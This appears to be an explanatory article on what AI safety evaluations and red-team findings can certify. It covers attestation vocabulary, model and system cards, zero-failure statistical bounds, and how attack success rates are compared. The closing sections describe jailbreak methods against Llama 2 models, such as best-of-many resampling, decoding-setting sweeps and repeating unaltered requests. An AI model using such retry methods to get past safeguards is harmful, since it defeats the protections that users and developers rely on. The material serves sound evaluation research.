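# Safety attestations for deployed AI systems: what evaluations and red-team findings can certify

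## What a safety attestation says and what it is made from

A safety attestation is a named party's statement to others, who may act on it, that a given AI system has a given safety property under given conditions. Developers make these statements when they release a model, vendors in sales material, and auditors and public institutes in reports. Anyone who acts on the statement is called a relying party, and may be a customer, a regulator, an insurer, a court or a member of the public.

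The evidence usually comes from evaluations and red teaming. An evaluation is a planned test with a fixed procedure and a rule for scoring the outputs. Red teaming is a search, by people or programs, for inputs or situations that make a system fail. In *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa reserve the term for testing by third parties, but developers also use it for testing by their own staff.

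Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for oversight. Kaur argues that a test result provides evidence about some claims but not others, and that the task is to state which. Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who have concluded that the tests are close to worthless.

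### Attestation in conformity assessment

Attestation has a settled meaning in conformity assessment, the practice of showing that products, services or organisations meet stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international vocabulary, defines it as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. Before that statement is issued, someone tests the object by a set procedure to determine one or more of its characteristics. Someone then reviews whether the tests were suitable and adequate for the requirement, and decides whether they demonstrate that the object meets it.

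A test result is therefore an input to an attestation, which is issued only after a review and a decision. ISO/IEC reserves the term "certification" for attestations by a third party that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object being assessed. An attestation by the provider, the first party, is a "declaration", even if a consultant makes it on the provider's behalf and under its control. Under these definitions, a system card, the report a developer publishes on its own system's tests, limits and safeguards, is at most a declaration.

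A warranty is a promise that gives the buyer a legal claim if it turns out false. An attestation is different, and ISO/IEC notes that its assurance does not by itself provide any contractual or other legal guarantee.

NIST's *Attestation*, an entry in a lexicon on the website of the US standards institute, shortens the definition to an assertion that the requirements "have been fulfilled". The 2020 text is more carefully worded and covers only fulfilment that someone has demonstrated. A demonstration can be sound by its own standards while the system still fails somewhere the testers did not look. ISO/IEC also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A count of harmful answers in last month's tests can be verified, but a claim about how the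 system will respond to next year's customers can at best be validated.

AI practice fits this scheme loosely. A developer that publishes test results but never states what result would have counted as failing has left out the specified requirement and, strictly speaking, has attested to nothing. Kaur wants laboratories to register their decision criteria before they test, partly to stop them from reframing the results afterwards. Relying parties still act on statements that lack such criteria, which is reason enough to treat the statements as attestations and to ask what result would have led the developer to withhold them.

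### FactSheets, model cards and system cards

A supplier's declaration of conformity is a written assurance that a product meets a standard, usually based on tests the supplier ran itself. Such declarations have long been used in telecommunications and transport. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, 2018) proposed an equivalent for AI services, voluntary at first, with sections on purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance. It suggested that third-party certification might follow, but probably only where the stakes were highest, and cited children's toys as a product for which US regulators already refuse to accept a supplier's declaration alone. Because suppliers who choose their own metrics and test conditions may choose flattering ones, the paper called for standards to specify both.

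Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card two months later, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They asked developers to publish a one- or two-page record with each trained model, in nine sections that include intended use, evaluation data and caveats, and to break the results down by group. One of their two sample cards covers a public classifier of toxic comments. The classifier's first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better, which is a good argument for publishing a new card with every release. The format spread widely, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards and found that they had a moderate effect on downloads. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format enough to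 prevent misleading cards.

System cards were introduced because a model rarely works alone. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of image classifiers that all predict what a picture contains, but are used in one system to flag harmful content and in another to recommend posts. Meta's first system card covered how Instagram ranks its feed. The accompanying technical paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), aimed to give an overview of a system's components, their interactions and the data they use. The cards were meant to explain systems, and Meta warned that they would go out of date as those systems changed.

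OpenAI used the format to present evidence of safety. When it opened its image generator to more people in July 2022, its *DALL·E 2* page linked to an account of risks and limitations. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which credits model cards and earlier system cards as inspiration, consists largely of red-team findings, test results and descriptions of safeguards.

### From a test to someone's reliance on it

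Take an invented case. A pharmacy chain puts an assistant, built on a commercial language model, on its website to answer customers' questions about medicines. Before the launch a tester gives it 520 adversarial prompts, that is, prompts written to draw out harmful answers, and it gives no harmful answer. The chain then advertises the assistant as "red-teamed and safe". (The chain is fictional, but the number is the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests that developers and researchers often use.)

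A customer comes to trust the assistant about a dose in four steps. The test using those prompts produces scores, someone draws a finding from the scores, someone writes up the finding as a claim, and the customer relies on the claim. Any of these steps can lose information or introduce errors.

Scoring is the least visible of the four. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, describes a test program that reported a large number of successful jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model past its safeguards. When the researchers read the replies, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, which the scorer had matched. That mistake makes a system look worse than it is. A scorer can also pass a harmful answer as harmless, and then a clean result, one with no observed failure, partly reflects the scorer's errors. This is the more likely error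 for the pharmacy, since a wrong dose in a polite, well-formed sentence contains no phrase for a simple rule to match.

To turn scores into a finding, evaluators have to decide what the scores measure. The usual measure is the harm rate, the share of trials that end in a harmful output. Kaur argues that this rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for eliciting the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is assumed to be attacking, and how) and the way the testers sampled. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

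An evaluation's result even depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. In the card for its model Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model had responded more harmfully than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. As Kaur points out, users receive responses, and the card doesn't give enough information to calculate the rate per response.

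Whoever writes the claim then decides which qualifications to keep. OpenAI kept an important one in the DALL·E 3 card by stating that it did not intend its red teaming as a comprehensive assessment of all possible risks. Advertising copy would leave out such a sentence. People who rely on the claim often cannot recover the missing qualification, because they have only the claim and usually less expertise than the people who ran the tests. Arnold and colleagues compared FactSheets with food labels with this gap in mind.

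### What a complete claim names

A complete claim first identifies the system in enough detail for someone else to tell whether they have the same one, which takes more than the model's name. Arnold and colleagues observe that safe components can make an unsafe system and that a safe system can contain unsafe components. OpenAI's red teamers tested DALL·E 3 through both its API and ChatGPT, which had different safeguards and could give different results.

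The property being attested is safety. NIST's definition, quoted by Spring and Bawa, is that a safe system does not "under defined conditions" lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Security is a separate property, meaning resistance to intentional and unauthorised acts. Because safety is defined under conditions, a safety claim that states none is incomplete. For tests, the conditions are the procedure, the scoring rule and the test distribution Q, which is the mix of inputs and situations the testers drew from.

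The strength of a claim depends on its bound and its confidence level, as in "a harm rate below X per cent, with 95 per cent confidence". Mitchell and colleagues called for confidence intervals as early as 2018. A clean result always yields some bound of this form, and more trials make it tighter.

A claim also needs a period of validity, which a date alone can seldom define. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) asks evaluators to list the events that would make a finding obsolete, such as substantial further training, a change of components or a new context of use. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which concerns deployments where several AI agents interact, is stricter. It ties certification to one deployment and requires recertification after any change to the resources, the model, the prompt or the rules the agents work under. The procedure carries over to a new deployment,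 but the old numbers do not. Conformity assessment can accommodate such limits, since under ISO/IEC's terms the body that issued a statement can suspend or withdraw it.

Finally, the claim should identify who is making it and who it is meant for. Staufer and colleagues read 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025 and found that 12 gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave any about their background.

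The pharmacy's advertisement does poorly against this list.

| Part of the claim | What "red-teamed and safe" supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System | The assistant, by name | Model version, instructions, filters and medicines data at the time of the test |
| Property | "Safe" | Which harms count: wrong doses, overlooked drug interactions, help with deliberate misuse |
| Test conditions | "Red-teamed" | The number and source of the prompts, whether the tester followed up, the scoring rule |
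| Strength | Nothing | A bound on the harm rate and a confidence |
| Period of validity | Nothing | The test date and the changes that would end the claim |
| Parties | The chain, as advertiser | Who ran the tests, who decided that they sufficed, and which readers may rely on the result |

The chain had a count of trials and a count of failures, and dropped both. They are the most informative things it knew.

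### Claims in order of strength

Some claims about AI safety need much more evidence than others. The claim that a failure exists needs the least. It states that a particular system produced a particular harmful output under a stated procedure, and one reproduced case is enough to support it, provided someone has checked that the output is harmful.

A claim that the harm rate is bounded requires more evidence. It states, with a given level of confidence, that the system fails less often than a given rate on the test distribution Q. Supporting it takes a run of trials, a reliable scorer and an honest description of Q. The claim does not cover the deployment distribution P, the mix of inputs and situations the system meets in use. Extending it to customers requires a further premise that connects Q to P.

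Showing that one system fails less often than another is harder still. The usual evidence is a pair of attack success rates, each the share of attack attempts that obtain a prohibited output under a stated procedure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such pairs often fail to support the conclusion, either because they compare unlike things or because the numbers are poor measures of what they are meant to capture. Because of sampling error, a comparison also needs more prompts. By Kaur's figures, if the harm rate is one in a hundred, reliably testing whether one system has halved another's rate takes over ten times as many prompts per system as ruling out that rate for a single system with a test that finds no failures. Even if one system does fail less often, both may be bad. The claims here are ordered by how hard they are to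 support with evidence, and a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones.

A claim that a system lacks a capability covers every way of bringing it out, including ways nobody has tried. The strength of the claim therefore depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out what a system can do. Kaur points out that when the behaviour is rare, a run of prompts that fail to produce it is nearly as likely from a capable system as from an incapable one, however long the run. A determined campaign of attacks can give better evidence, but only if the testers know how often the same campaign succeeds against a positive control, a reference system known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference systems, but almost none report the success rate.

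The broadest claim is that a system is safe in general. It covers all harms, all users, all uses and, as people usually read it, all later versions. No finite set of tests can establish this, and under NIST's definition the claim is not well formed until someone specifies the conditions. The pharmacy advertises general safety, but its 520 prompts are evidence only about a bounded harm rate on one set of adversarial requests.

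## What a run of clean tests establishes

The pharmacy's assistant answered 520 adversarial prompts without giving a harmful answer. We can turn that count into a bound if we assume that each prompt has the same chance p of drawing a harmful answer and that the trials are independent, meaning that one outcome does not change the chances of the next. The chance of a harmless answer is then 1 − p, and the chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)^n.

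If p were 5 per cent, 520 harmless answers in a row would be all but impossible, and if it were one in a million they would be almost certain. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean run only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which for n = 520 is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. With 95 per cent confidence, the assistant's harm rate on prompts of this kind is no higher than that.

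### The rule of three

A quick approximation for the bound is 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) for small p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For the pharmacy, that is 3/520, or 0.58 per cent. Medical writers discussed this "rule of three" as early as 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug companies still use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

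The exact formula is the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives a confidence interval for a proportion directly from the binomial distribution and also works when some trials fail. The figure of 0.57 per cent is one-sided, meaning that the whole 5 per cent allowance for error goes on the upper limit. A two-sided 95 per cent interval puts half of it there, which raises the pharmacy's upper limit to 0.71 per cent. The bound also depends on the chosen confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the exact formula over the rule of three because it works at any level. At 99 per cent, the pharmacy's one-sided bound rises to 0.88 per cent.

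The 95 per cent means that evaluators who always set bounds this way will set them too low at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that this assistant's failure rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below 0.57 per cent, because that probability also depends on what there was reason to believe before the test.

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the harm rate. The true rate may be zero, and a short test gives a high bound even for an excellent system. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* notes this problem in drug safety, where companies that use the rule to assign a frequency to an unobserved side effect can make it look more common than it is. But a bound of 0.57 per cent is not very low. The clean result is still compatible with 57 harmful answers in 10,000 requests like those in the test.

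The calculation also assumes that the scorer catches every harmful answer. When a trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients were studied and for how long. For an automated scorer, the equivalent question is how often it classes a violating response as acceptable. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, calls this the false-safe rate. The benchmark's designers built their group of scoring models to keep this rate low, because most models they test rarely produce unsafe answers and the scorer has to catch the few that occur. If the pharmacy's scorer caught only half of all harmful answers, the bound on the true harm rate would double, to about 1.15 per cent.

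### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

A regulator or customer usually has an opinion about a system before seeing the tests, and wants to know how much the results should change that opinion. Kaur measures this by comparing two hypotheses. Under the first, the system poses an elevated risk and has harm rate p. Under the second, it is acceptable and has a lower harm rate rp, where r is between 0 and 1. Kaur mostly sets r at one half because safety reports most often claim a 50 per cent reduction.

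The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting it from the riskier system divided by the chance of getting it from the acceptable one:

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 means the test provides no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the system is acceptable. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of either 0.1 per cent (elevated) or 0.05 per cent (acceptable), the ratio is 0.77. Someone who started with a 50 per cent chance of elevated risk should lower it to about 44 per cent.

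Kaur rearranges the formula to find how many prompts would bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)], which is roughly −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

Halving the odds of elevated risk (τ = 0.5) takes 138 clean prompts if the riskier rate is 1 per cent, 1,386 if it is 0.1 per cent and 13,862 if it is 0.01 per cent. It takes about ten times as many prompts when the harm is ten times rarer.

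Kaur also calculates the probability of false certification, the chance that a system with an unacceptable harm rate passes by producing no failures. This is again (1 − p)^n. A system that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand trials has a 59.4 per cent chance of producing no harmful answers in 520 prompts. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes 2,995 prompts.

| Elevated harm rate | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts | Chance of elevated risk afterwards, starting from 50% | Chance that a system at this rate passes 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
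|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 7% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 44% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 49% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

The 59.4 per cent figure is the chance that an unsafe system gets a clean result, not the chance that a system with a clean result is unsafe, and the two can differ widely. Suppose that 100 vendors each run the 520 prompts, that 20 of their systems have a harm rate of 0.1 per cent and that the other 80 never fail. About 12 of the 20 will pass, along with all 80 of the others, so the share of unsafe systems falls only from 20 per cent before the test to roughly 13 per cent among those that pass.

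Existing test sets are large enough for common harms and too small for rare ones. Kaur examined eight widely used suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 prompts needed at a harm rate of 1 per cent, and none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1 per cent. (The eight don't all measure the same thing. One consists of harmless requests and checks whether models refuse too much.)

For some harms, even running many more trials would not help. If an evaluator can run at most N independent trials, a clean result can reach the threshold τ only when the elevated rate is above roughly −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]. With 100,000 trials and the modest goal of halving the odds, this boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that below it, evaluators should look for other kinds of evidence rather than ask for bigger benchmarks. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological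 weapons, falls below the boundary, since the rates for such categories are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

### The cost of a wrong release

The threshold τ depends on what a mistake would cost. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Release has the lower expected cost when the odds of elevated risk, after the test, are no greater than 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds O multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the ratio must be no greater than

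τ = 1 / (L × O)

A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts at even odds, has a threshold of 0.01. The regulator should ask for 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1 per cent, 9,204 if it is 0.1 per cent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 per cent. The pharmacy, with 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1 per cent, has a ratio of 0.073. From even odds, that justifies a launch only if an unsafe launch would be at most about 14 times as bad as a delay. Given the harm a wrong dose can do, a launch on this evidence alone is hard to defend.

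The prior odds deserve more suspicion than the rest of the formula because developers tend to judge their own systems favorably. A developer who puts the odds of elevated risk at one to ten needs only 458 prompts, while the regulator needed 915. Readers can check the decision only if the developer publishes both L and O.

Some published grades don't account for the losses a harmful answer would cause. *AILuminate* gives each system a single top-level grade to help non-technical users with yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release or buy it. The grades are calibrated against the best systems now accessible. A hospital and a games company would see the same grade for the same model, though their losses from a harmful answer could differ enormously. A model as safe as the best available system may therefore be safe enough for one of them but not the other.

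### Related prompts and repeated answers

The calculations so far assume that the 520 prompts are independent. But test writers often reword a smaller number of templates, and a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the next. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for prompts from the same template. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

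Suppose that the pharmacy's tester wrote each of 52 requests in ten wordings, and that ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9 and the effective sample is about 274 prompts. A beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from one family to another, gives a bound of about 0.82 per cent, compared with 0.57 per cent for independent prompts. This method is sounder than putting 274 into the rule of three, which gives 1.1 per cent. Kaur warns against that shortcut because the Clopper-Pearson interval needs a whole number of independent trials and the design effect is only an approximation for the variance. If all ten wordings of a request always succeeded or failed together, the tester would in effect have run 52 trials, and the bound would be 5.6 per cent.

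An evaluator can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because identical outcomes have no variation to correlate. The evaluator has to get the value from another source, such as an earlier version of the system that sometimes failed, or assume a cautiously high one. A bound on a clean result from reworded prompts therefore always depends partly on an assumption, and the 5.6 per cent in the example shows how much that assumption can matter.

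Sampling several answers to the same prompt creates the same difficulty, but more severely. The Claude 2 card reports four flagged prompts out of 328. Kaur treats the prompts as the independent units and calculates a useful 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the rate per prompt. Dividing four by the 1,640 sampled responses gives 0.24 per cent, which is the correct rate per response only if each flagged prompt produced exactly one harmful response. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever any of its five responses was worse than the fixed refusal, there could be from four to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24 to 1.22 per cent of those sampled.

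The responses were also far from independent. Kaur reports that, according to the card, the model went wrong in about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts. A prompt that works for an attacker half the time is a different problem from one that works once in a thousand attempts, but each would count as one of the four.

Anthropic's *Claude 2*, the model's public announcement, went further and called it "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses on a large internal set of harmful prompts. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If Anthropic's internal set was close in size to the 328, and the harm rates were similarly low, the "2x" figure needed an error margin, which it lacks.

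NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces a February 2026 report, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Running more trials per question makes either estimate more precise, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it must also account for the choice of questions. Among 22 language models, NIST found pairs that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

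The pharmacy's bound of 0.57 per cent is a claim about a larger population of prompts similar to the 520 tested. It assumes that the 520 are a roughly random sample of that population, which AdvBench is not. For the 520 prompts themselves, the clean result is close to a fact, uncertain only because the model might answer the same prompt differently another time.

NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models for such analyses, which are regression models that can separate variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. In its data, AI models had the same average score, about 83 per cent, on two sets of reasoning problems, but were more consistent from one attempt to the next on one of the sets. The method helps less with a clean safety test, which has no variation to separate.

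Guidance specific to safety tests is harder to find. NIST invited comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until the end of March 2026. A response from Princeton University quotes the draft as focusing on model capabilities and mentioning other properties, such as robustness, in passing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The document recommends a power analysis to check that a test has enough items, and varied items so that shared quirks distort the results less. It also tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This advice applies to the pharmacy's test, but the document explicitly excludes red-team testing, refusal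 testing and the interpretation of results, where someone with 520 harmless answers most needs guidance.

### How much depends on Kaur's assumptions

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint. That would matter more if the mathematics were new, but Kaur says it is not and traces the zero-failure bound to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Anyone can check the main figures with a calculator, though the assumptions behind them are more open to dispute.

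Developers have published few measurements for leading models, so Kaur assumes the harm rates and describes them as "defensible rather than authoritative". The columns in Kaur's table of sample sizes correspond to a category's true harm rate, so a laboratory testing a category "with a one percent base rate" may make one claim and a laboratory testing a rarer harm may make only a weaker one. This makes the table awkward to use, because a laboratory that already knew the rate would not need the test. It makes more sense to read p as a limit that someone chooses in advance. If the pharmacy decides not to tolerate a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, it needs 2,995 clean prompts to rule that rate out with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the true rate is.

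Comparing a rate with half that rate is also a choice, and it makes clean results look weaker than some alternatives would. If the acceptable system never fails, r is zero and the required number of prompts falls by about half, but the number rises to five times Kaur's if the acceptable rate is nine-tenths of the elevated one. A zero rate is the most favourable case, and even then a test that was short by a factor of 100 would still have far too few prompts.

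Small tests are best at detecting gross failure, which a comparison of two nearby rates also does little to reveal. A system with a harm rate of 5 per cent would have less than one chance in a hundred billion of passing 520 independent prompts. The pharmacy's tester therefore has good evidence that the assistant's safeguards aren't simply broken for this kind of request, which was worth finding out before launch.

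Finally, the boundary below which benchmarks cannot help depends on the budget of 100,000 trials. A budget ten times larger lowers it by a factor of ten. Kaur also assumes that trials are roughly independent, and accepts that a skilled attacker who adapts to the system's answers may get much more evidence from each attempt.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers met the same limit long before language models. Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what anyone could conclude about such a requirement from software that had run without failing. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant average rate and that the observer starts out with no information about that rate. After t₀ hours without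 a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To get an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers would first have to observe a billion. For the pharmacy, 520 clean prompts give about an even chance that the next 520 of the same kind will be clean.

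In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long the testing would take. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

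Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the deployed system receives one input a day, the average wait falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. They thought this exception had little use for flight control, where the software handles ten or more inputs a second. A customer-service assistant is a better candidate, since a tester can send it a year's worth of difficult requests in an afternoon.

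Even so, the required number of tests grows with the number of requests the system receives. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant receives 1,000 requests of the tested kind a year, and the chain wants less than a 10 per cent chance of any harmful answer among them. The harm rate must then be below about one in 9,500, and establishing that with 95 per cent confidence takes some 28,400 clean trials. An assistant with a million such requests a year would need 28 million. Littlewood and Strigini's formula requires only 9,000 trials in the pharmacy's case. They expected the two approaches to agree to within an order of magnitude unless the observer started with very strong beliefs.

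Strong beliefs would need their own evidence, most obviously the developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all n attempts, and one knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe releases, the probability that the next is safe would be 6/7, so the odds that it poses an elevated risk would be one to six. In Kaur's formula, with an unsafe release counted as 100 times as bad as a delay, those odds reduce the number of clean prompts required at a 1 per cent harm rate from 915 to 559, which is still more than the pharmacy's 520. This reduction depends on knowing that the earlier releases were safe and that the new system resembles them, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software developers could usually show either.

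If the tester had found three harmful answers and the developer had fixed them before a clean rerun, only the trials after the last fix would count towards a bound on the repaired system's failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault and make the system worse by any amount, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards seems able to rule this out. A clean rerun of the same 520 prompts would still be weak evidence, because the developer has just adjusted the system to pass them.

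Safety engineers have responded to these limits but have not overcome them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while another part of the standard states that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had claimed only that every method has some limit, which depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

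By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini expected other doubts to take over, in particular whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the procedure for judging outputs. Evaluators of language models can already send hundreds of thousands of prompts, so they face the same doubts. Doubling the number of prompts makes up for a scorer that misses half of all harmful answers at random. But if the scorer never recognises a wrong dose in a well-written sentence, the pharmacy could run a million prompts and still record no failures of that kind.

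## What a red-team finding establishes

The pharmacy chain's 520 prompts came from a fixed list. Suppose the chain also hires a red teamer, who spends a day talking with the assistant and tries a different approach each time it refuses. She eventually gets it to recommend a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. She then repeats the conversation from the start and gets the same answer.

Once a pharmacist confirms that the dose is dangerous, the finding shows that the assistant, as the chain had configured it that day, can give a dangerous dose. This is true even though the tester was trying to make it fail and forty earlier attempts produced no failure. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this sort of red teaming as an "existence proof", and exempt it from their criticism of red-team statistics because it doesn't try to measure anything. If the tester had found no failure, the chain would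 have learned only that one person with her skills found none in a day.

Kaur quantifies this asymmetry by comparing the hypothesis that some procedure can get the harmful output from the system with the hypothesis that none can. A reproduced finding multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the tester would report such an output from a system incapable of producing it. If such false alarms occur 1% of the time, the odds rise by a factor of 100. When the output is rare, an unsuccessful run of prompts barely changes the odds.

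The same harmful answer can be much weaker evidence about how often the system fails. Suppose one of the 520 prompts on the fixed list had drawn a harmful answer, and that the elevated harm rate is 1 per cent and the acceptable rate 0.5 per cent. A system with the elevated rate would produce about five harmful answers on average, and one with the acceptable rate between two and three. By Kaur's formula, a single harmful answer therefore cuts the odds of elevated risk to about 15 per cent of what they were. If the rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, it raises the odds by about half. Kaur's abstract describes a clean result at the higher rates as "outweighing" a single failure. The clean result is stronger evidence, but the word is easy to misread because both results favour the acceptable system at those rates.

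Reproducing a failure can take many attempts, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a conversation leads to a dangerous dose in 2 per cent of attempts, there is an 82 per cent chance that ten reruns will all miss the failure. It takes 149 reruns to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again. So a developer who tries a reported failure a few times and cannot reproduce it has not refuted the report.

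### Hit rates and harm rates

The red teamer sent 200 messages and received 12 harmful answers. The chain should not use that 6 per cent rate to estimate how often its customers' questions will get a harmful answer. She chose each message because she thought it might cause a failure, and after the first success she probably spent the next hour on variations of it. All 12 may come from a single weakness that no ordinary customer would run into.

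The hit rate can also be too low. A red teamer who concentrates on elaborate deceptions may never ask a plain question, such as one about a child's dose, that customers ask daily and the assistant gets wrong every time. Unless the chain knows how her messages relate to what customers ask, it can't tell whether 6 per cent overstates or understates the harm rate customers face.

The figure might still seem useful for comparisons. If the same red teamer gets harmful answers from a rival's assistant 12 per cent of the time, the chain would like to advertise that its own is twice as safe. Developers and researchers often compare attack success rates in this way.

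### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues approach the question as statisticians approach a medical trial. The percentage observed in a trial is an estimate of the rate in some wider population. A new drug's two-year survival rate and an old drug's three-year survival rate estimate different things, so a higher rate for the new drug wouldn't show that it is better, however large the trial.

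An attack success rate estimates the chance of success under a threat model. The threat model has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker might have, and what resources and constraints the attacker works with. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing these rates can support a conclusion about safety only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the observed rates are valid measurements of those quantities.

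The number of attempts often violates the first condition. An attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved, such as getting the model to comply with a particular harmful request, and an evaluator may count a goal as achieved if any one of many attempts succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one. The established method got one response per request, while the new method got 392, eight under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. A separate scoring model then chose the most promising of the 392 for judgement. A request that works once in a hundred attempts has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392.

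Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much the settings themselves mattered by repeating the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 requests, sampling 49 responses to each request under every setting. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 attempts likely.

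Two simplified cases show how retries can affect the success rate. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the rate is 0.2 for a single attempt and still 0.2 for the best of 49. If each of the 100 requests succeeds one time in five, the single-attempt rate is again 0.2, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 1. A relying party needs the best-of-49 rate if it is concerned about attackers who can retry many times, and the single-attempt rate if it is concerned about customers who ask once.

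Sending an unaltered request repeatedly can work nearly as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing each method about 50 attempts per request, and compared them with a baseline of sending each unaltered request once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat unaltered, but 50 times each, and reached a success rate of 0.83. The best of the 17 methods scored 0.88 on that model, and most scored below 0.6. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges, but it suggests that much of the methods' apparent effectiveness came from repeated attempts.

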